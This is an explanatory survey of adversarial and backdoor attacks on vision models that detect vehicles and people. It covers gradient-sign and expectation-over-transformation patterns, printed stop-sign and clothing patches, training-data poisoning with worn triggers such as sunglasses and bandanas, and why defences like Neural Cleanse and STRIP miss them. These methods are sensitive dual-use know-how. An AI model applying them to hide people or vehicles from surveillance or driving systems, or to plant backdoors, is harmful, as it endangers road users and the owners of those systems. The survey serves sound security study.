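# Adversarial and Backdoor Attacks on Vision Systems That Identify Vehicles and People

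## How recognition systems find vehicles and people, and two ways to make them fail

An object detector is a computer model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box around the object, a class name such as "truck" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Surveillance cameras, driver-assistance systems and some weapons rely on detectors to pick out vehicles and people.

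Two kinds of attack make detectors fail. An evasion attack changes the scene or the image so that an already trained, untampered model makes a mistake. Researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to this. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training, usually by adding altered examples to the training data, so that the model learns a behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger, is in view.

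### From camera frame to labelled box

To find the one truck in a frame from a roadside camera, a detection network starts by scoring a dense set of overlapping rectangles, called candidate boxes, spread over the whole frame. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, puts their number at from a thousand to a million. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives 20,000 for one part of Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015 that researchers still use in tests.

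Detectors come in two main designs, both described in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Faster R-CNN works in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that may contain an object of any class, then another part names the class and adjusts the box. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family produces boxes and class scores together in one pass. Both designs produce many more scored candidates than there are objects in the image.

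Many detectors calculate a candidate's confidence by multiplying two scores. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write it as the objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) times the score for the class. A candidate around the truck with an objectness of 0.9 and a "truck" score of 0.8 therefore gets 0.72. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software drops every candidate below it, so an attacker only has to lower this candidate's score from 0.72 to 0.45. But many candidates surround the same truck, at slightly different positions and sizes, and the software still detects the truck if a single one stays above the threshold. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives this as a reason why detectors are harder to evade than models that put one label on a whole image.

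The surviving candidates usually include several boxes around the same truck, and most detectors remove the duplicates in a last step called non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes until none are left. Intersection over union measures the overlap by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) mentions 30% as a typical limit. Some recent detectors can work without this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a model with two output paths. One produces a single box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image. The other still removes duplicates afterwards and is usually slightly more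 accurate.

Detection differs from classification, which labels an image or a cropped part of it without locating anything, and from identification, which determines the specific individual, such as whose face it is or which of many white vans. A surveillance system may chain these tasks, using a detector to find people and a separate face-recognition model to compare each face with a stored gallery. An attack on one stage can leave the others working. NIST cites printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer escape face recognition or pass as somebody else. A detector can still draw a box round a person wearing such frames and label it "person".

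### Four ways to get a truck wrong, and how to count them

In the frame with the truck, the detector may miss the truck, draw a good box but label it a bus, label it correctly but draw the box around only the cab, or report a second truck on an empty stretch of road. *TIDE* (2020), a tool for diagnosing detectors, adds two more types of error: boxes that are both misplaced and mislabeled, and duplicate boxes. An error's type doesn't always show which part of the network caused it. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE classifies as bad placement came mainly from the part of the detector that assigns classes, which suggests that a well-placed candidate box often existed but scored too low to be chosen.

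*BadDet* (2022) describes four failures an attacker can cause with a backdoor in a detector: reporting an object that isn't there, misclassifying an object near the trigger, misclassifying objects across the whole image, and missing objects. Its example of the first is a false "person" on a highway, which could make a self-driving car brake and cause an accident.

Testers measure a detector's performance by running it on images in which people have already marked the true objects. A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose the test images contain ten trucks, and the detector returns eight boxes marked "truck", six of them correct.

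- Precision is the share of the boxes that are right: 6 out of 8, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the trucks that the detector found: 6 out of 10, or 0.60.
- F1 combines them as twice their product divided by their sum: 0.90 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

All three depend on the threshold. Raising it usually removes false boxes but also loses real trucks. Average precision avoids this dependence by using the whole ranking. If the eight boxes are sorted by confidence score and the two wrong ones come fourth and seventh, the precision at each newly found truck is 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/8. The average precision is the sum of these values divided by the ten trucks, so the four missed trucks count as zero and the result is about 0.54.

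Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over all classes. Many papers also average it over increasingly strict overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and even good detectors score well below 100% on that scale. In *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), the three untampered models scored between 37.0 and 50.4 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

A fall in mAP can come from any of the failures above. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of attacks on radar images, therefore also reports the share of objects missed (41.3% under its attack) and the number of false alarms per image (about one).

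### What each attacker needs

An evasion attacker needs access only to the scene and doesn't change the trained model. Anyone who can paint a truck, print a patch or choose a shirt can try it. The hard part is computing the pattern, which requires either knowledge of the target model or a reasonably similar substitute.

A backdoor attacker must influence the model before its owner puts it to use. NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. The attacker has to put the trigger into the training set, and somebody has to bring it in front of the camera later. Access to the training code can replace access to the data, especially when the owner hands the training to an outside firm. Dunnett and colleagues argue that such access is realistic, since developers often train on other companies' platforms or start from a model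 from elsewhere. They also found that altered data alone often failed to plant a dependable backdoor in a detector, even at very high poisoning rates (the share of training images that the attacker has altered). Their own attack also changes the training objective, so it requires control of the training process itself.

| | Evasion attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training, and again at the scene |
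| What the attacker must know | The target model, or a model that behaves like it | The trigger, and a way into the data, code or model |
| What the attacker must touch | The object, the clothing or the image | Training images, labels, code or the model; later the scene |
| The model when no pattern is in view | Untouched | Close to normal |

The last row shows why backdoors are a problem for buyers. Wang and colleagues point out that a backdoored detector keeps the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy on clean images, so an ordinary acceptance test does not expose it. An evasion attack plants nothing in the model. It exploits a weakness that arises from normal training, which the buyer can at least look for by attacking the model before an enemy does.

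### White-box, black-box and transfer

Researchers classify evasion attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, internal parameters and training data. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. NIST calls an attack gray-box when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

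An attacker without inside knowledge of the model has two main options. The first is to query the model repeatedly, adjusting the images based on its answers. NIST reports that recent methods against image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service, but probably not to the detector inside somebody else's drone. Cao and colleagues add that heavy querying easily raises alarms. The second option is transfer, in which the attacker computes the pattern on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target. Transfer is usually the more relevant option for painted vehicles and printed clothing, but it makes the attack considerably weaker.

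How much an attack weakens when it is computed on one model and used on another depends on how alike the two models are. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an attack computed directly on a Faster R-CNN model cut its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. An attack computed on Mask R-CNN, a close relative that also traces the outline of each object, cut the same Faster R-CNN model's mAP to 8.8, a smaller but still severe drop. Newer detectors built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, seem to be harder targets for patterns made on older designs. In *Corrupting Attention* (2026), a direct attack cut one such detector's score from 42.1 to 0.97, while several attacks computed on substitute models left scores between 12.7 and 28.6, even though they could alter the image more.

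Results for printed patches vary similarly. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that YOLOv9's mAP was 6.95% on one set of pedestrian photographs when the patch was made using YOLOv9 itself. Across all configurations, the paper claims only that scores fell below 45%. A single figure for an attack therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was used to make the pattern and which model it was tested on.

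### Why a success rate needs a baseline

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error the attacker intended. It sounds simpler than mAP and is easier to inflate.

In the earlier example, the detector found six of ten trucks. Suppose someone paints a computed pattern on all ten, and the detector then finds only three, all from the original six. The pattern hid three of the six trucks it could have hidden, a success rate of 50%. Counting all seven missing trucks would give 70%, but the detector had already missed four of them without the pattern. Now suppose that plain grey panels covering the same area, used instead of the pattern, hide two of the six. Most of the effect then comes from covering part of the truck, and the computed pattern accounts for one additional truck in six.

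Careful papers make the first of these corrections. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which concerns models that spot faked images, counts only the fakes that the model caught before the attack. Cao and colleagues define the usual rate for detectors as one minus the fraction of objects still found after the attack, out of those the detector found in the clean image. For the trucks, this is 1 − 3/6, or 50% again.

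Real experiments also use controls like the grey panel. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) drove toy cars towards a camera with a printed patch on the hood, and the patch changed the detected class in 95.9% of cases. A patch of random pixels with the same size and shape did so in only 3.7%, which makes the 95.9% convincing, at least for toy cars. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) used a grey patch to rule out mere covering as the cause, and the wearer in *DAP* (2023) hid the patch on his T-shirt with his hand to show how the detector performed without it. Tests also need to keep conditions such as lighting constant. In one set-up in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019), the detector missed the target in every frame under LED light but found it in some frames under a halogen bulb, so a test that changes both the lamp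 and the pattern cannot separate their effects.

Even with a good baseline, an attack's measured success depends on what counts as an error. Cao and colleagues show pedestrians wearing a patch that makes the detector draw several small boxes on each of them instead of one. None of these boxes overlaps the true box enough to count as a detection, so the mAP drops almost to zero and the usual success rate counts the person as hidden, but a car that brakes for any box would still brake. Cao and colleagues propose counting a person as hidden only if no box touches that person. This test is strict, since a neighbour's box that clips the person's elbow makes the attack fail, but it also leniently counts a whole image as a success if one person in it is hidden.

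A detector under a wrong-class attack can still report an object's true class alongside the false one. Dunnett and colleagues tested the original BadDet backdoor on COCO against FCOS, a one-stage detector. They measured a success rate of 99.45%, meaning that nearly every object with the trigger received the false label. In 75.94% of cases, however, the detector also reported the object under its true class in a second box.

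## From altered pixels to printed objects, 2013 to 2018

The first evasion attacks on neural networks altered image files. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it output "ostrich". The search minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the attacker's chosen label. It succeeded on every image they tried. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and people could hardly see it. The same kind of search made a car classifier stop recognising cars. Szegedy and colleagues named these altered images adversarial examples.

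Random noise does far less damage than computed changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the ones used to compute them, even networks trained on a separate set of digits, though often at low rates. Examples computed on a network with two layers of 100 units fooled a version with 200 units per layer 6.6% of the time. Random noise about 1.7 times as strong never fooled the larger network, and noise about five times as strong fooled it 4.3% of the time.

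### The gradient sign step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation. It is easiest to follow on a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. (Pushing it down takes the reverse.) All the small changes then act in the same direction. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score moves by

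ε × m × n

With 1,000 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the model outputs "truck" for any score above zero, an image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and loses the label, although no input changed by more than 0.01. With 10,000 inputs, the same change per input would shift the score by 10. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 weights have an absolute value of 0.1, changes of 0.01 with random signs typically move the score by only about 0.03.

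A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image x it may behave almost as if it were. Write J for the loss on the correct label y, θ for the network's parameters and η for the change to the image. Then

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, so it plays the part of the weights. The same reasoning as before gives the change that raises the loss most:

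η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, using the same routine as training. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. Later attacks take many smaller steps and keep the total change within ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, where the calculation is exact. With ε at 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. Much smaller changes are enough on larger colour photographs. In one example from the paper, a change the size of the smallest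 step in an 8-bit image file changes the label given to a photograph. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives an error rate of around 63–69% for the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Why a camera spoils the pattern

All of these attacks require control of the image file. Somebody who wants to hide a truck can paint the truck but can't edit the camera's image of it. Kurakin and colleagues took a first step in 2016 by printing altered images and photographing them with a phone, and many of the photographs still fooled a classifier. The set-up made the attack easier. According to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), the camera faced the page almost squarely, and printed markers let the software warp, crop and resize each photograph back to the shape of the original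 file.

Without that correction, a change in the camera's position or the light can disrupt the attack. A gradient sign pattern assigns each pixel its own small change, often with opposite signs for neighbours. If the camera moves back until one of its pixels covers two neighbours with changes of +0.01 and −0.01, the changes average to zero. If it moves sideways, each change lands on a different pixel and is multiplied by a weight it wasn't computed for. A change in the light alters every value at once, often by much more than 0.01. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) add that a sensor may fail to register very small changes, that printers cannot reproduce every colour, and that the attacker has no control over the background.

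Sharif and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition model identify the wearer as another person of the attacker's choice. They allowed the pattern to be clearly visible but confined it to the frames. They collected a set of photographs and computed one pattern that worked across all of them, with a penalty for colours the printer could not produce. The test conditions were mild, much closer to those of a face scanner at a door than those of a street camera. Athalye and colleagues describe portraits taken head-on from a single viewpoint, and Eykholt and colleagues note that pose, distance and lighting hardly varied.

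### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues built the variation into the calculation itself. Their method, expectation over transformation, starts with a set T of changes that the image may undergo on its way to the network, such as rotation, rescaling, noise and different light. It then looks for an altered input x′ that does well on average over T:

maximise over x′: E [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

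P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label y′ after the transformation t. The distance d measures how different the altered image x′ and the original look after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight given to this difference. At each step the software draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient for each one and moves x′ along the average gradient.

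The logarithm penalises patterns that work from only one side. A pattern that gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side has an average logarithm of about −2.3. A pattern that gives 0.6 from both has an average of about −0.5, so it scores higher.

For a solid object, the transformation is the rendering, in which software wraps the texture round a 3D model and draws it from a random angle. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed this way and took 100 photographs of it while walking round it and moving it up and down. Google's Inception-v3 classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing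 did not cause the errors.

Covering a wider range of transformations usually requires a more visible pattern, and the method does not guarantee that the pattern will work from views outside that range. For the turtle, the range included every rotation, but the farthest simulated camera was only 20% farther away than the nearest. A car approaching a road sign covers a far wider range of distances.

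Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, abandoned subtle changes and used expectation over transformation to compute a small, conspicuous image that somebody can print and place anywhere in a scene without knowing what else is in view. This first adversarial patch was a forerunner of the patterns that researchers later put on clothing and vehicles. When Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence, though this single result does not show how often the patch works. The patch also exploits the classifier's need to give the whole picture one label. A detector could box the sticker, label it a toaster and still report everything else on the table.

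### The dispute over moving cameras

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that such patterns pose little danger to a car, because its camera views a sign from many distances and a pattern works at only some of them. Even if the detector briefly missed a stop sign, they argued, software that takes a majority vote over recent frames would still register it.

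Researchers computed altered stop signs against the YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered with the repeated gradient sign step. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, almost no difference, but it missed so many unaltered signs at that distance that the attack had little room to show an effect. Some patterns computed against a separate sign classifier worked better from farther away, probably because they were coarser. In a road test with large printed signs fixed to a real one, the detector rarely failed, though it once mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames.

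All three attack methods in that paper compute a pattern for a single view, so the experiment shows that single-view patterns fail on the road. It leaves open whether a pattern could work from most views, a question Lu and colleagues raised themselves.

Eykholt and colleagues answered this question for classifiers. Like Athalye and colleagues, they averaged over many views, but they included real photographs of stop signs from different distances and angles alongside simulated variation. A mask confined the pattern to the sign. One version of the pattern was a full poster that looked like a faded stop sign, and others were a few stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art. They had built the two road-sign classifiers they attacked, so they had full access to them.

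The stationary test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees off centre. The first classifier labelled both the poster and the abstract stickers "Speed Limit 45" in all 15. The margins were sometimes thin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier assigned the abstract stickers a confidence of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". The graffiti stickers worked in 10 of the 15 positions, and four of their five failures were at 5 feet. In the road test, a car approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. The poster produced the chosen label in 100% of those frames and the abstract stickers in 84.8%. Similar stickers fooled the second classifier in 87.5% of frames. The first classifier labelled an unaltered sign correctly in every frame of its road test.

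However, the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before the classifier processed it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the original videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They offered several reasons:

- Cropping tightly and resizing to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which was supposed to be the hard part.
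- The classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to overcome.
- A detector's boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern shifts about inside the box.
- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues had tested looser, partly random crops. These lowered the rate at which the classifiers gave the chosen wrong label to 70% for one and 60% for the other, so the exact crop mattered but didn't account for the whole effect.

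Two months later, some of the objectors built a working attack on detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs. They found the highest "stop sign" score of any box in each frame and adjusted one shared pattern to lower the average of those scores. The pattern fooled Faster R-CNN when they inserted it digitally into new videos, and it also fooled YOLO. A barely visible change was enough for a single image, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign heavily. They printed three versions and drove past them. Faster R-CNN easily detected the first two but missed the third, which had the most extreme pattern. They acknowledge that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have contributed to that miss.

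Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then produced stronger results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The version of YOLO they attacked divides the image into 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805 boxes, any one of which can detect the sign. So their method lowers the highest "stop sign" probability among all the boxes, over many simulated sizes, positions and perspectives. They computed the patterns on YOLO v2 and also tested the poster on Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

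| Pattern | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results refute the claim that nobody could fool a detector with a printed object from a range of distances, but not the argument about voting. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN still found the sign in about 60% of frames, so a majority vote over the whole video would have detected it. The patterns worked up to about 30 feet, which a car at 20 miles per hour covers in one second. If the software stores a detection made from farther away, missing the sign in the last second may not matter. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles and real autonomous cars to future work.

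Whether a car would stop depends on which frames fail and how the rest of the software handles them, so a success rate per frame is not enough to predict it. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) tested one such component, the tracker that follows objects from frame to frame. Tracking made attacks harder, but carefully made examples still succeeded. Researchers were still asking the larger question in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

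### Why the weakness exists, and whether current models have it

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" in the space of all possible images, close to almost every ordinary image but so small that random sampling hardly ever hits one. This explains how a network can score well on ordinary test images and still fail under a deliberate search. The idea fits less easily with printed objects. Lu and colleagues pointed out in their October 2017 paper that a pattern that works over a range of distances and angles needs a continuous set of misclassified images, and they saw no reason for a network's errors to form one. They suspected that close cropping had only made such a set appear to exist. The turtle is evidence that such sets do exist, at least at a nearly constant distance.

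Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they are nearly linear, so many tiny changes add up to a large one, as in the worked example. This contradicted the common view that networks fail because they are too nonlinear. Simple linear models have the same weakness, and designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposed a different explanation, but described the linear one as generally accepted at the time.

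Later measurements contradict the strict form of the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and behave exactly linearly within each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear in the gradient sign direction than in a random direction. The same problem had appeared in the December 2017 attack on detectors, where large steps along the gradient stalled and the search needed hundreds or thousands of very small ones. The linear calculation therefore gives an attacker a good starting direction but does not fully explain why networks fail.

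Newer designs are still vulnerable. The 2025 review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin) describes deep networks as vulnerable and treats repeated gradient steps as an effective attack in practice. The direct evidence comes from the 2026 experiments described earlier, in which patterns computed on a transformer-based detector and on YOLOv9 drastically cut the scores of those same models. These results cannot be assumed to apply to closed commercial models, because attackers lack the access needed to compute patterns on them in the same way.

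## Backdoors set off by objects in the scene, 2017 to 2026

A backdoor's trigger can be as ordinary as a pair of sunglasses or a sticky note. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer specifies the network's design, withholds some test images, and accepts the trained model only if it does well on them. A dishonest firm could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output, but the customer would see the extra parts. Gu and colleagues showed that a single network with the customer's design can learn both to perform its normal task and to respond to the trigger.

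### Training on poisoned images

The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, and labels the copies with whatever the model should output when the trigger is in view. The network then trains on the originals and the copies together, mostly in the usual way. (In a few cases Gu and colleagues had to adjust settings such as the step size.)

Their first test used a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another, such as a 7 as a 3. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor. On digits with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

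Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that this training minimises as two sums:

Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ)

The first sum runs over n clean images xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ, and training without poisoning would minimise only this sum. The second runs over m poisoned images x′ⱼ, all given the attacker's label yₜ. As before, θ is the network's parameters and ℓ is the loss on a single image. The poisoning rate is m / (n + m).

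The two sums hardly conflict if the trigger never appears in clean images. Suppose a simple model outputs "truck" for any score above zero, and a typical truck scores 2. Poisoned training adds an input t, which is 1 when the trigger is in view and 0 otherwise, and gives it a weight of −5. A truck with the trigger now scores 2 − 5 = −3, so the model no longer outputs "truck". A truck without the trigger still scores 2, so the first sum doesn't change and no test on clean images can reveal the new weight. The digit networks are close to this case because the corner pixel is always dark in clean images.

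Ordinary objects that resemble the trigger can also set off the backdoor. If the trigger is a blue square and a blue tarpaulin gives t a value of 0.5, a truck with a tarpaulin scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the network misses it without any attack. If the clean training images include such trucks, missing them raises the first sum, which pushes the network towards a more specific sign of the trigger.

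A real network has no separate input for the trigger, so it has to learn to detect it from the pixels. Gu and colleagues found evidence of this in the first layer of the digit networks, where some filters had specialised in detecting the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present.

The traffic sign network was a Faster R-CNN detector, trained on 8,612 American road images to find stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the detector labelled 90.3% to 94.2% of the altered stop signs as speed limits. The backdoored versions had an average accuracy of 87.1% to 90.2% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the version without a backdoor. The bomb version lost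 more accuracy on speed-limit signs, recognising only 76.3% of clean ones, down from 88.3%, so a customer who compared its results for each class with those of a model without a backdoor might have become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This was early evidence that a trigger added to training images by software can also work as a physical object, but one photograph is not enough to establish the distances or angles at which it works.

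Anyone reviewing the training data by hand could catch this attack by noticing a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping the labels correct. In a simple version, the attacker puts the trigger only on correctly labelled speed-limit signs, hoping the network will learn to associate the trigger with that label. The association tends to be weaker because the network can already recognise these signs without the trigger. Wenger and colleagues describe another kind of clean-label poisoning that uses no trigger. It makes the model misclassify a specific set of images, usually from one class, and does not generalise to new images.

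### Glasses, tattoos and earrings

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images, as a dishonest member of a data team might. The target was a face-recognition model for 1,283 people, trained on about 600,000 images. The attacker wants the model to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one chosen person, perhaps an employee with access to most of the building.

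The attackers pasted pictures of glasses onto photographs of other people and labelled the results with the chosen person's name. With 57 such images in the training data, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time, counting only answers with a confidence above 0.85. The 57 images were only about 0.01% of the data, but the average person in the set had fewer than 500 images, so by a rough calculation the poisoned ones made up about a tenth of those with the chosen name. To make one particular photograph pass as somebody else, five slightly noisy copies of it were enough in all ten trials.

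Five friends then posed at five angles in a real pair of sunglasses and a real pair of reading glasses. For each person, Chen and colleagues trained the model on photographs of the other four and tested it on the fifth, whose face was not in the training data. With the sunglasses, two of the five passed as the chosen person in every photograph after 40 poisoned images. The other three never reached 100%, even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though after 80 poisoned images everyone succeeded from at least one angle. Each person had only five photographs per pair of glasses, so one success counts as 20%.

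In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that had to be computed for each wearer. Ordinary glasses from a shop can trigger a backdoor, so anyone who knows which pair to buy can use it.

In a larger test, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects on or near the face, and collected 3,205 images. They then retrained the last layers of three existing face-recognition networks to recognize these ten people. The table shows the attack success rate when 25% of the training images were poisoned. Models without a backdoor gave the attacker's label about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten people. In the last column, the attacker could supply images of only ten of the 75 people in the training data and poisoned a quarter of those images.

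| Object worn | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | VGG16, 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | not tested |

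Wenger and colleagues call the effect on normal accuracy negligible. That holds for VGG16, whose accuracy stayed at or above 98% with every object except the earrings. DenseNet's accuracy fell more, from 100% to between 90% and 94% for five of the six objects other than the earrings.

Earrings worked poorly as a trigger. Even with 40% of the training images poisoned, VGG16 gave the attacker's label only 80% of the time, and its normal accuracy dropped to 75%. The tattoos were about as small, so size was not the reason. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected the network's answer and found that they were mainly in the middle of the face. When they moved the objects with editing software, earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time, while success fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses moved off the face and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. A face-recognition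 network learns to rely little on the edges of a portrait, so a trigger there has less effect.

Wenger and colleagues also found that an attacker could poison the training data without photographing anyone wearing the trigger object. When they used photographs edited to add sunglasses and bandanas, volunteers wearing the real objects set off the backdoor about as often as edited test images did. Chen and colleagues had needed a mix of real and edited photographs, but they had also made the added glasses nearly transparent to hide them from reviewers.

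### Why the early defences missed worn objects

Chen and colleagues tried two simple checks on the training data. Counting the images per person didn't help, because the counts were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of images that differed most from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones.

Wenger and colleagues tested four more elaborate defences that earlier researchers had evaluated only on patterns added by software. One of them, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small change that would push any image to the same label, which would suggest a built-in trigger. It flagged 60% of the models that had dot stickers as the trigger, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none of those with tattoos or bandanas.

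Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for training images that produce unusual activity inside the network. On average they found between 41% and 54% of the poisoned images, depending on the object. Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged more than half of the clean images. When Wenger and colleagues removed all the images Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points, so the remaining poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor.

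STRIP checks incoming images while the model is in use. It blends each image with several others and tests whether the label stays the same, as it should if a strong trigger is forcing the answer. It caught between 11% and 41% of the images in which a person wore the trigger object.

These defenses assume that a trigger makes the network behave unusually. A block of random pixels does, but a bandana resembles things the network has already learned to recognize. Wenger and colleagues found that images with and without a worn trigger activated largely the same neurons. Worn objects also become fainter when STRIP blends the image with another picture.

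Face-recognition backdoors still work in more recent experiments. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) used 500 poisoned images to plant a backdoor in a model that identifies 1,595 people. The trigger worked 99.19% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 98.34%.

### Four goals against a detector

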